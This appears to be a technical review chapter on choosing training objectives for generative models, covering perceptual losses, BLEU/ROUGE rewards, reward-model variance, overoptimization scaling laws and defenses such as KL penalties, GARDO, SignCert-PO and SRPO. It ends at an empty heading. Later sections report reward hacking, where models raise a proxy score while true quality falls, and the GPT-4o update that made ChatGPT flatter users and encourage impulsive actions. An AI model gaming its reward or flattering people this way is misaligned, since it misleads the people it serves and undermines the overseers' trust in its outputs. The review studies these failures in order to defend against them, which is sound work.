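DPO's loss is differentiable even for text because it doesn't require sampling during training. The model only computes the probabilities of two existing answers, as in ordinary language-model training. DPO therefore learns from human judgments through a gradient, without the separate reward model that direct reward backpropagation uses.

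In early tests with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO. When people compared summaries of forum posts, they preferred DPO's to PPO's 58% of the time.

The drawback of DPO is that it learns only from the pairs it has, while a reward model can score whatever the policy produces next. Liu and colleagues tested on image generators whether the samples should come from an up-to-date model. They used a reward to choose the best and worst image in each group as a pair for DPO. In one version, the original model generated all the images. In another, they replaced it with the newly trained model every 40 steps. The second version did better than the first, but Flow-GRPO outperformed both.

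## Does a measure that predicts human judgment also train a model well?

Engineers often choose an objective by checking how well it predicts people's judgments of existing images or texts. This assumes that a better predictor also trains a better model. But the check only covers how the measure ranks outputs in a test set, while training pushes the model toward any outputs that score well, including kinds the test set lacks.

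### Eleven measures and forty-four networks

Ding and colleagues tested the assumption on designed measures of image quality. They first screened 17 measures with the recovery test described earlier, trying to reconstruct a photograph by minimizing each measure. They dropped poor performers and near-duplicates, kept ten, and added absolute pixel error as an eleventh.

They then trained 44 networks, one per measure for each of four tasks: removing noise, removing blur, enlarging photographs and compressing them. They trained each network first on absolute pixel error and then on its assigned measure. Twenty-five people compared the results of every pair of measures on every task for 20 photographs, a total of 4,400 image pairs. At least five people judged each pair, with the original photograph in view.

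In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a measure scored best on that measure. The training had therefore worked, so if people disliked a network's images, the measure was probably the cause.

LPIPS and DISTS, which both compare VGG's internal values, gave the best results on three tasks. MS-SSIM and absolute error did best on denoising. Many of the other measures did worse than absolute error, the simplest of the 11. MS-SSIM predicts human ratings far better than absolute error does, but its advantage over absolute error as a training loss was not statistically significant on any task.

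Denoising requires the network to remove noise, while the other tasks require it to restore lost detail. Networks trained on LPIPS or DISTS sometimes left noise in smooth areas, where the noise resembled texture. MS-SSIM and absolute error favor smooth images, which helps with denoising but hurts results on the other tasks.

Ding and colleagues also checked how well the measures predicted people's choices between the new images. The table compares this with each measure's performance on TID2013, a standard test set of 3,000 images with artificial damage such as noise and blur. The last column averages the four tasks, and random guessing would score 50%.

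| Measure | Correlation with human ratings on TID2013 | Agreement with people's votes on the trained networks' images |
|---|---|---|
| VSI | 0.89 | 51.3% |
| FSIM | 0.85 | 52.5% |
| DISTS | 0.83 | 73.2% |
| GMSD | 0.82 | 47.7% |
| MS-SSIM | 0.82 | 62.8% |
| LPIPS | 0.67 | 76.2% |

VSI, which gives extra weight to the parts of an image that attract attention, had the best record on TID2013. On the new images it did about as well as a coin flip. LPIPS had one of the worst records on TID2013 and was the best predictor on the new images. (A measure overrates the images from its own network, which affects the last column, but that network appears in only 10 of the 55 pairings.)

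The experiment used 20 photographs and judges aged 18 to 22. Ding and colleagues caution that other networks or starting points could produce different flaws.

### Why measures that discard information fail

In the recovery test, every measure's score improved substantially, even when the picture got worse. The measures that recovered the photograph, including MS-SSIM and DISTS, are injective. They never give two different images the same internal description, so only the original can have a distance of zero. Most of the others reduce an image to a smaller set of features. Many images, some of them ugly, share the original's features and therefore get the same score.

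GMSD shows how this happens. At each pixel $i$, it computes $g(i)$, the size of the local change in brightness. It compares these values for the two images with the formula $r$ from SSIM, which equals 1 when two numbers match, and then takes the standard deviation over all pixels:

$$\text{GMSD}(x,y)=\text{std}_i\big[r(g_x(i),\,g_y(i))\big]$$

GMSD compares the changes in brightness between neighboring pixels, and lower scores are better. A row of pixels with brightness 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5 has the same changes as a darker copy with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, so the GMSD between them is zero. The denoising networks trained on GMSD produced rather dark images, and Ding and colleagues suspect the reason is that GMSD doesn't penalize this kind of darkening.

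The standard deviation adds another flaw, which is that GMSD gives a perfect score of 0 to an image damaged equally at every pixel. In an example with four pixels, GMSD is 0 if the similarity is 0.6 at all of them, but 0.17 if it is 0.6 at one and 1 at the other three.

FSIM and VSI also depend heavily on the size of brightness changes. Networks trained to remove blur using any of these three measures produced severe ringing, or false ripples around edges. Training on VIF, which can rate an image above its original, exaggerated contrast and usually made the images worse.

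Keeping all the information isn't enough to train a model well, though, because absolute error and MS-SSIM both keep it and still produce blur. It isn't strictly necessary either, since LPIPS left artifacts in the recovery test but trained good networks, perhaps because those networks had already trained on absolute error and started close to the right answer.

A measure can also mislead researchers who use it to compare finished systems. *Human Perceptual Evaluations for Image Compression* (Patel, Appalaraju and Manmatha, 2019) reports 17,160 human judgments of images from four compression methods: two neural networks trained on MS-SSIM and the conventional formats BPG and JPEG 2000. On a standard set of photographs, one of the networks had the highest MS-SSIM at every file size, but people clearly preferred BPG. The comparison does show that a high score is weaker evidence of quality when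 a system has trained on that score, though it doesn't isolate the effect of training on MS-SSIM because the methods differed in more than their training loss.

### A loss built on random weights

Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test in 2025, using the photograph-enlarging network described earlier. They built six losses on the DISTS formula and changed only the network that supplies the features. Five of these feature networks were trained on large image collections, and the sixth was a copy of VGG with random weights. They measured how well each loss predicted human ratings on four test sets, then used that loss to train the enlarging network.

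| Network inside the loss | Correlation with human ratings | Quality after training on the perceptual loss alone | Quality with an adversarial loss added |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.853 | 59.37 | 61.80 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.810 | 54.37 | 62.12 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.774 | 56.53 | 61.64 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.750 | 57.85 | 61.87 |
| CLIP-ViT | 0.701 | 42.04 | 61.99 |
| VGG-16, random weights | 0.638 | 57.99 | 55.71 |

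The loss with random weights was the worst predictor of human ratings, but it came second when used alone as a training loss, well ahead of ResNet-50 and CLIP-ViT. The rank correlation between the first two columns of numbers is only 0.2, though six losses are too few for a precise estimate.

Zhang and colleagues don't explain why random weights worked so well. One plausible reason is that random filters still respond to edges and textures, and the DISTS formula also compares raw pixels, so matching all of these would still pull the output toward the original.

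With the adversarial loss, the five pretrained networks finished within half a point of one another, so the choice among them hardly mattered. The random network fell to last place. The standard deviation across the six losses was 5.863 with the perceptual loss alone and 1.555 with the pixel, perceptual and adversarial terms together. Adding the pixel term alone had already reduced it to 2.211, mainly by improving the CLIP-ViT version.

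The quality scores came from four automatic measures, and no people rated the images. The scores sometimes differed badly between measures. When the enlarger trained on the pixel and CLIP-ViT losses, its images scored the best of the six on one measure and the worst on two. Since measures can fail on images unlike those they were tested on, the exact ranking deserves less confidence than the one from Ding and colleagues.

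### BLEU and ROUGE as rewards

The same question arises for text when reinforcement learning (RL) is used to raise a word-overlap score such as BLEU or ROUGE. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a translation model trained first on next-word prediction and then by RL on a variant of BLEU for single sentences. The reward was the share of the output's short word sequences that appear in the reference translation, or the share of the reference's sequences that appear in the output, whichever was smaller.

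In English-to-French translation, RL raised the BLEU score of an ensemble of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 examples on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average went from 4.46 without RL to 4.44 with it. Human translations averaged 4.82, so there was still room to improve. The Google researchers offered three possible reasons why the ratings didn't rise: the sample was small, the gain in BLEU was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU didn't match what people perceive as quality. They left RL out of their experiments on Google's production data.

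Paulus and colleagues found a much larger conflict when they trained a summarizer on ROUGE. Raters scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| RL on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

In one article, the racing driver Jenson Button missed a race because his car failed. The RL summary said he had finished ahead of a rival, and it ended in fragments such as "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, against 41.58 for the readable summary from a model trained on next-word prediction. ROUGE-1 counts matching words regardless of their order, so fragments can score as high as sentences. Training on another version of ROUGE, which counts matching pairs of words, produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length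 and often stopped abruptly.

The combined objective kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and had the best human ratings, so ROUGE was useful as one part of an objective.

RL on a formula can also work well by itself. In *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the reward was a variant of BLEU that also takes the uncorrected sentence into account. RL improved both this score and people's ratings, and the two correlated highly. A good answer was probably more likely to match a reference than in summarization, because a corrected sentence usually stays close to the original and the test data had four references per sentence.

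Two studies replaced some or all of the word counting in the reward with learned measures. In *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), the reward included measures based on question answering, and raters found the summaries significantly more relevant. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) describes using RL to train translation models on BLEURT, a network trained to predict human ratings of translations. For German-to-English translation, BLEU fell from 30.21 to 28.94, but people found that the translations left out less of the meaning. Accuracy improved unevenly across languages, and fluency did not improve significantly.

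### ROUGE against a learned reward

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The researchers trained and monitored the labelers, who agreed with them 77% of the time. The researchers then fitted a reward model to the comparisons and used PPO with a KL penalty to train language models to score highly on it.

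In 61% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those written by Reddit users. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the users' summaries, 43% of the time. Length explains part of the advantage of human feedback, since the models trained with it wrote longer summaries. After adjusting for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

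These figures don't isolate the effect of a learned reward, because the supervised models learned from ordinary Reddit users and the reward model learned from carefully trained judges. A fairer baseline would have been trained on examples written by the same judges, but Stiennon and colleagues considered those too expensive to collect.

Their comparison with ROUGE is more direct. They generated up to 2,048 summaries of a post with the same supervised model and picked the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a reward model. As the number of candidates grew, the summaries chosen by ROUGE score peaked in quality earlier, and at a much lower level, than those chosen by reward model score. This method, called best-of-N, involves no training, so differences in how well RL worked can't explain the result. Stiennon and colleagues also found that when best-of-N and PPO reached the same average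 reward, people judged their summaries similar in quality.

The researchers also measured how often different predictors agreed with a person's choice between two summaries from the same model. The table compares two 6.7-billion-parameter models.

| Predictor | Summaries from the supervised model | Summaries from the model trained on human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 70.8% | 60.4% |
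| Reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Length | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |

Even people found the better model's summaries harder to tell apart. The reward model still predicted a person's choices about as well as a second person did, while ROUGE's accuracy fell to chance. Even at the start, ROUGE predicted people's choices no better than summary length did.

Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier version of their reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties. As the penalty weakened, people's approval of the summaries rose and then fell. Under the strongest optimization, the reward model's scores and people's preferences moved in opposite directions. The reward model also made mistakes that people would be unlikely to make. When comparing a post's title with the same title written twice, the larger reward model scored the single title higher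 only 58.4% of the time.

### An accurate reward can train slowly

A reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can still be a poor objective for RL, as Razin, Wang and colleagues proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but the gradient depends on how far apart the scores are for the answers the policy is likely to produce.

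Suppose a policy has three possible answers to a prompt, and two reward models score them from −1 to 1.

| Answer | Probability | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49.5% | 1.00 | 1 |
| Poor | 49.5% | 0.98 | −1 |
| Gibberish | 1% | −1 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks all three pairs correctly. Model 2 ranks gibberish above the poor answer, so it gets one pair in three wrong. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer, the gradient for each is

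$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's probability and $\bar r$ is the average reward. Under model 1 the average is 0.97, because nearly everything the policy writes gets almost full marks. The gradient for the good answer is 0.015, and even the poor answer has a small positive one. Under model 2 the average is 0 and the gradients are 0.495 and −0.495. After one step of size 1, the good answer's probability is 49.8% with the accurate model and 72.3% with the inaccurate one.

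The variance of the rewards over the policy's own answers is 0.04 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to $1/\sqrt[3]{\text{variance}}$. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. Since the variance depends on the policy, a reward model can be good for training one language model and bad for another.

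They tested the idea on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, using an existing reward model in place of human judgment to supply the true reward. One of the reward models used for training had perfect accuracy but gave most answers similar scores, so its scores had low variance. Training with it raised the true reward much more slowly than training with reward models that ranked only about two-thirds of the policy's answer pairs correctly. After one pass through the data, the correlation with improvement in the true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 for an average of variance and accuracy.

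The less accurate models lost their advantage with longer training, because the true reward leveled off sooner with these models and sometimes fell. In another experiment, the reward model with the highest variance was inaccurate, and training on it produced the largest gain in its own score but not in true reward.

The choice of algorithm also affects how much the spread of the scores matters. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group of answers, so in the example it would enlarge the gap between 1.00 and 0.98 whenever a group contained no gibberish. Most of the experiments used RLOO, which doesn't do this, although Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also apply to GRPO. Best-of-N depends only on the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it. Stiennon and colleagues' comparison with ROUGE therefore tested how well each measure ranks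 summaries, but not how quickly a policy would learn from it.

### What a good training objective needs

These results show that accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor way to choose between objectives. VSI and ROUGE agreed with people no better than chance on the outputs of newly trained models, while LPIPS and the learned summary reward stayed much more accurate and gave better results. An objective has to stay accurate on the outputs that training produces, and stronger optimization moves those outputs further from the ones people have judged.

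A measure used for training must also never give top scores to bad outputs, as GMSD can. For RL, its scores must differ enough among the outputs the model already produces. A correlation with human ratings doesn't show whether a measure meets either requirement.

Designed and learned objectives can each pass or fail on all three counts, so the evidence favors neither kind in general. It supports testing a candidate objective by training a model on it and asking people to judge the results. Stiennon and colleagues did this repeatedly and added the judgments of the new models' summaries to the data for the next reward model.

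## How each kind of objective is exploited, and which defenses work

Any objective that stands in for human judgment contains errors, and training can raise the score by exploiting them. Backpropagation is riskier than reinforcement learning (RL) in this respect, though by less than it might seem. The gradient shows how to change an output to raise its score, whether or not the change improves the output, whereas RL has to find such a change by trial.

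In the one-number example from the opening section, the output is $x=\theta+\epsilon$ and people's true reward is $-(x-3)^2$. Suppose a reward model reproduces this reward except for a ripple half the size of the earlier one:

$$r(x)=-(x-3)^2+0.1\sin(100x)$$

The ripple changes each score by at most 0.1, but it changes the slope by up to 10. At $x=0.031$, the true reward has a slope of 5.9 and the ripple has a slope of −10, so the gradient is −4.1 and points away from the best answer. Gradient ascent from there moves the output left to $x=0.022$, where it stops at a small local maximum. The output's score rises by 0.025, while its true reward falls by 0.055.

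Averaging over random outputs with standard deviation $s$ multiplies the ripple by $e^{-(100s)^2/2}$. With $s=1$, as in the original example, almost nothing remains. With $s=0.03$, the ripple can still change the average slope by up to 0.11. With $s=0.01$, it can change the slope by up to 6.1, which is just enough to reverse the gradient near $\theta=0.031$.

This protection comes from the spread of the outputs, whichever estimator is used. Pathwise and score-function estimates have the same average, so averaging enough pathwise gradients also cancels the ripple. Training becomes vulnerable when the outputs are nearly identical or when the generator can adjust each one separately. Large image generators can adjust images separately to some extent, because each sample of starting noise produces its own image.

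However, averaging removes only narrow errors. If a reward model gives higher scores to all reddish pictures, random variation between pictures won't cancel the error, and RL can exploit it too.

### Attacks on perceptual losses

Researchers look for weaknesses in a trained network by constructing adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to make the network give the wrong answer. LPIPS is vulnerable to such examples even though engineers designed its form, because it uses a trained network to compare pictures.

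*Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) describes tests with a reference picture and two distorted copies. The attack adds an imperceptible change to the copy that the measure rates as closer to the reference. This change often reverses the rankings from LPIPS and similar measures, while people's opinion stays the same.

*R-LPIPS* (2023) found that changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 was enough to produce a large LPIPS distance between two pictures with the same content. The paper proposes R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS trained on adversarial examples. R-LPIPS correctly gave small distances for the pictures on which attacks on LPIPS had produced large ones, but this is an easier test than withstanding attacks designed against R-LPIPS itself.

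*LipSim* (2023) reports an attack on DreamSim, another perceptual measure. A perturbation of size 0.5 halved DreamSim's agreement with human choices, and one of size 2.0 reduced it to zero. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading the smaller perturbation evenly over a 224 × 224 color picture changes each value by about 0.0013, a third of a brightness level in an ordinary digital photograph. The paper's own measure, also called LipSim, limits how quickly the measured distance can change as a picture changes, so it can guarantee that a small enough perturbation won't reverse a clear choice.

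These attacks show that the measures' gradients can be unreliable, but they are only indirect evidence about training. Most of the attacks make a good picture score badly, while a generator exploits a loss by making a bad picture score well. The ringing and darkening described in the previous section are examples of bad pictures scoring well, and they came mainly from information that the formulas discard. A loss with a reference also has a natural stopping point, the original.

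### Sharp rewards

A reward model has no such stopping point. At the CVPR 2026 computer vision conference, Kim and Sim, in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argued that backpropagation exploits rewards mainly where they are sharp, meaning that a tiny change to the image can lower the score a lot. They measured the sharpness of a reward $r$ as

$$S=\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x)-\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert<\rho}r(x+\delta)\Big]$$

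where $\delta$ is a change to the image $x$ and $\rho$ limits its size. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, a preference model, using DRaFT. As training proceeded, they also scored the images with two other preference models. Sharpness had a correlation of −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. That fits their explanation, but many things change together during a training run, so the correlations don't establish that sharpness caused the decline.

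Kim and Sim replace each score with the lowest score nearby. On the ripple, the lowest reward within 0.032 of each point never falls as $x$ moves toward 3, except very close to the peak, so the false crests disappear. Searching every direction around an image would take too much computation, so they take one small step in the direction that lowers the reward fastest and compute the training gradient there. They do the same with the generator's parameters. The reward model needs no retraining.

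The table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of prompts. HPSv2.1 comes from the same family as the training reward, while PickScore was not used in training. The original generator scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

| Method | HPSv2.1, plain | HPSv2.1, flattened | PickScore, plain | PickScore, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 | 28.28 | 20.67 | 20.91 |
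| AlignProp | 24.93 | 32.02 | 20.21 | 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 | 35.81 | 21.96 | 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 | 35.57 | 21.91 | 21.92 |

Plain AlignProp raised HPSv2.1 while PickScore fell below its starting value, a typical sign of reward hacking. Flattening reversed the fall. It also raised HPSv2.1 for every method, so some of the benefit probably came from more effective training in general. For DRTune, the gain in PickScore was negligible.

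Seventeen people compared images from two larger generators. They preferred the flattened versions in 57% to 65% of comparisons for visual quality and 57% to 68% for how well the image matched the prompt. Kim and Sim say the study was too small for definitive conclusions.

### The same reward with and without its gradient

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li et al., 2025) provides a more direct test by training the same generator, FLUX, on the same reward, HPSv2.1, with both methods. Ten trained annotators and three experts rated images for 500 prompts, with five annotators per prompt.

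| Training | What the generator receives | HPSv2.1 score | Rated excellent overall | Rated excellent for realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.289 | 5.3% | 8.2% |
| ReFL | Gradient | 0.298 | 3.1% | 5.5% |
| DRaFT-LV | Gradient | 0.296 | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| DanceGRPO | Score only | 0.297 | 3.7% | 5.3% |

All three methods raised the reward by about the same amount and produced fewer images that people rated excellent overall. On that rating, DanceGRPO, which uses RL, fell between ReFL and DRaFT-LV, which use the gradient. DanceGRPO needed 480 GPU hours, compared with 16 for ReFL. In this test, the gradient made exploitation faster but not clearly worse at a given reward. Shen and colleagues reimplemented ReFL and DRaFT-LV, so small differences between the methods mean little.

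The choice of denoising steps also affects how the reward is exploited. Shen and colleagues trained three generators on PickScore, one on the earliest quarter of the noise levels, one on the last quarter and one on all of them. Annotators marked the image with the worst artifacts, such as excessive smoothness or saturation. Training on the last quarter produced the worst image much more often than training on the first. The layout has already formed by the last quarter, so the easiest way to raise the score is to alter color and texture. *Explore or Converge?* (Yan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies the preference reward only in the middle steps of RL for the same reason. ReFL and DRaFT-LV train only late steps, so some of their reputation for reward hacking may come from that choice and not from the gradient.

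### How far reinforcement learning can push a proxy

Stiennon and colleagues found that people's approval of summaries rose and then fell as optimization grew stronger. To study this pattern without collecting human ratings at every stage, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its choices, optimized policies against those proxies, and used the gold model to measure the true reward. For RL, it followed

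$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the trained policy $\pi$ makes its outputs than the initial policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$ did. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. With the illustrative values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the true reward changes as follows:

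| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 5.0 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10.0 | 100 | −1.51 |

The true reward peaks near $d=2.7$. Near $d=7.4$, the policy is no better than before training, though its proxy score may still be rising. For any positive constants, the formula reaches zero at $e\approx2.7$ times the distance at which it peaks. A better reward model might lower $\beta$. Lowering it to 0.4 moves the peak to $d=4.5$ and raises the maximum true reward to 1.79.

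The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits results from methods like DPO when GPT-4's preferences stand in for true reward. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. A correction that discouraged long answers didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

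Newer algorithms haven't removed the problem. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a gold reward model to test Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. When they trained Pythia-1B to summarize posts, the gold reward peaked at a KL divergence of around 100 and then collapsed, while the proxy reward kept rising. The proxy's accuracy on the policy's own summaries fell toward the 50% expected from guessing. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on general instructions, the share of its answers that the gold model preferred to human-written ones fell from 37.8% before training to 26.9% after.

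The effect of more preference data is harder to predict. Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that they didn't identify an explicit law for the effect of that number. When Ono and colleagues used more than a million comparisons, the reward model overfitted and the trained policies got worse.

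The decline can also begin early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes GRPO training for legal reasoning. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%. The KL divergence in the training logs was still below 0.01. In a larger comparison of 320 examples before and after training, 141 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right. The answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

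### Flattery in a deployed model

A proxy can also be wrong when real people supply the judgments. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025 made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

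Simon Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI as saying that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal".

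The main error here was probably in what the ratings measured. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer at the time, not that the answer was honest or good for them. A reward model that predicted thumbs-ups perfectly would still reward flattery. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The checks before launch had a similar weakness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts that offline evaluations missed the sycophancy and that testers weren't explicitly told to look for it. Some testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI proceeded because trials with users had favorable results. Those trials couldn't provide an independent check because they depended on users' immediate reactions, as the new reward did.

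OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to steer the model explicitly away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to add guardrails for honesty. Both measures specify by hand something the ratings had failed to capture.

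### Limiting how far the policy moves

The standard defense is the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but didn't measurably improve the gold reward, so in their experiments it offered no better tradeoff than stopping early. Ono and colleagues found that a very weak penalty didn't prevent a collapse.

A strong penalty also holds back useful changes. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies it only to images whose scores look suspicious. It ranks each batch by the training reward and by two other models, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. An image's uncertainty is the share of the batch it beats on the training reward minus the average share it beats on the other two. For example, an image that beats 95% of its batch on the training reward but an average of 45% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.50.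 Only the most uncertain images, about 10% of the total, receive the penalty.

GARDO also periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the policy, so the penalty doesn't keep pulling an improved policy back to its starting point. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from the most similar image in its group. It doesn't scale negative advantages, so bad images aren't rewarded for being unusual.

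He and colleagues also stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, because the division enlarges meaningless differences between similar images.

The table shows results after 600 steps of training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to write text correctly inside images. The training reward comes from a text-reading program, so it is a designed proxy. HPSv3 is a preference model that was not used in training.

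| Training | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 93% | 8.11 | 18.15 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 92% | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| The same, with a KL penalty on every image | 86% | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GARDO | 92% | 9.75 | 21.60 |

GARDO kept almost all the gain in text accuracy without lowering HPSv3. When the training reward was GenEval's rules for objects and positions, GARDO scored 95% on them, against 81% with the ordinary penalty, but its HPSv3 score was 9.27, below the original model's 9.70 and the ordinary penalty's 10.17. These are all automatic scores, and two of the other measures that He and colleagues call unseen are the models GARDO uses to choose which images to penalize.

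### Discounting fragile verdicts

Ono and colleagues use only one reward model. RL raises an answer's probability if its advantage is positive and lowers it if negative, so the most harmful errors are those that reverse the sign. Their method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign for answer $j$:

$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

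$A_j$ is the advantage, $h_j$ is the list of features that the last layer receives for the answer, and $\bar h$ is the group's average. The method then multiplies the advantage by $1-\varepsilon/\Delta_j$. With $\varepsilon=0.02$, an answer with an advantage of 0.2 and a feature distance of 4 has $\Delta_j=0.2/4=0.05$, so it keeps 60% of its influence. At the same distance, an answer with an advantage of 0.08 has $\Delta_j=\varepsilon$ and no influence. If the advantage is smaller still, the update reverses direction.

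The gold model rated Pythia-1B's summaries above human-written ones 15.7% of the time before RL, 21.0% after Dr.GRPO and 60.0% after SignCert-PO. An ensemble of three smaller reward models, a common alternative, reached only 6.1%. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, SignCert-PO did no better than Dr.GRPO (66.0% versus 66.9%), and a method that changes how the reward model is trained reached 78.3%.

SignCert-PO helped most when the reward model was trained on little preference data. It still needed the KL penalty, since its gold reward also collapsed when the penalty was very weak. Ono and colleagues used the gold model to choose the settings for every method, an advantage engineers don't have when the true reward is human judgment.

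### Subtracting the reward model's general tastes

Shen and colleagues' method, SRPO, targets broad errors. They report that HPSv2 tends to give higher scores to reddish images, PickScore to purple ones and ImageReward to overexposed ones. These models score an image by multiplying its features with those of a text. SRPO scores the same image with two versions of the prompt, one with a desired phrase such as "Realistic photo" and one with an undesired phrase such as "CG Render", and subtracts:

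$$r=f_{\text{img}}(x)^\top(C_1-C_2)$$

Here $f_{\text{img}}(x)$ is the image's feature vector, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the feature vectors of the two texts. Suppose the first feature represents redness and the second realism, with $C_1=(0.6,\,0.5)$ and $C_2=(0.6,\,0.1)$. The difference is $(0,\,0.4)$, so making the image redder no longer raises the reward. But the subtraction removes only biases common to both texts, so if the reward model associates realism with redness, part of the bias toward redness remains.

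Annotators rated 29.4% of FLUX's images excellent overall after SRPO training, up from 5.3% before. The share rated excellent for realism rose from 8.2% to 38.9%. The HPSv2.1 score stayed at 0.289, so a training method can greatly improve human ratings without raising a commonly used reward score.

SRPO also trains early denoising steps. It adds known noise to a generated image, lets the model remove a small part of that noise, and subtracts the rest exactly. But when Shen and colleagues used this procedure with the ordinary reward, only 3.9% of images were excellent overall, so most of the improvement came from the relative reward.

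Engineers design the phrases as part of the objective, and they have to know which quality is missing. Realism was also one of the qualities the annotators rated. The method works less well for styles that were rare in the reward model's training data. Training toward "Cyberpunk", for example, produced grid-like artifacts and little overall improvement.

### Reward models that follow the generator

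Christiano and colleagues kept their reward model current by collecting human comparisons throughout training. *HPSv3++* (2026) describes a cheaper approach for images. Its reward model trains in advance on pictures from generators of different quality and from successive stages of RL. During a later RL run, it stays fixed but receives a number indicating how far training has progressed and adjusts its scores accordingly.

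The adjustment addresses a problem with ordinary reward models, which give images increasingly similar scores as RL makes the images more alike. In one example, the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during RL, while that of HPSv3++'s scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67. The RL images had no human labels, so training the reward model on them only pushed the scores within each group further apart. The model has to learn which images are better through separate training on human comparisons and on rankings between generators.

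Twelve people compared pictures for 100 prompts from two versions of the image generator Qwen-Image, one trained with the reward model HPSv3 and the other with the newer HPSv3++. They preferred the HPSv3++ version 77.5% of the time. HPSv3++ also had a newer underlying network and 212,000 more human comparisons, so this result doesn't isolate the benefit of having the reward model follow the generator.

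FLUX's GenEval score under HPSv3 rose from 0.870 to 0.893 after 200 steps, then fell to 0.825 after 500. Under HPSv3++ it ended at 0.903. CLIPScore, another measure of how well an image matches its prompt, fell further under HPSv3++, from 0.271 to 0.246. Both reward models became more prone to hacking under aggressive training settings.

### Anchoring a learned reward with designed losses

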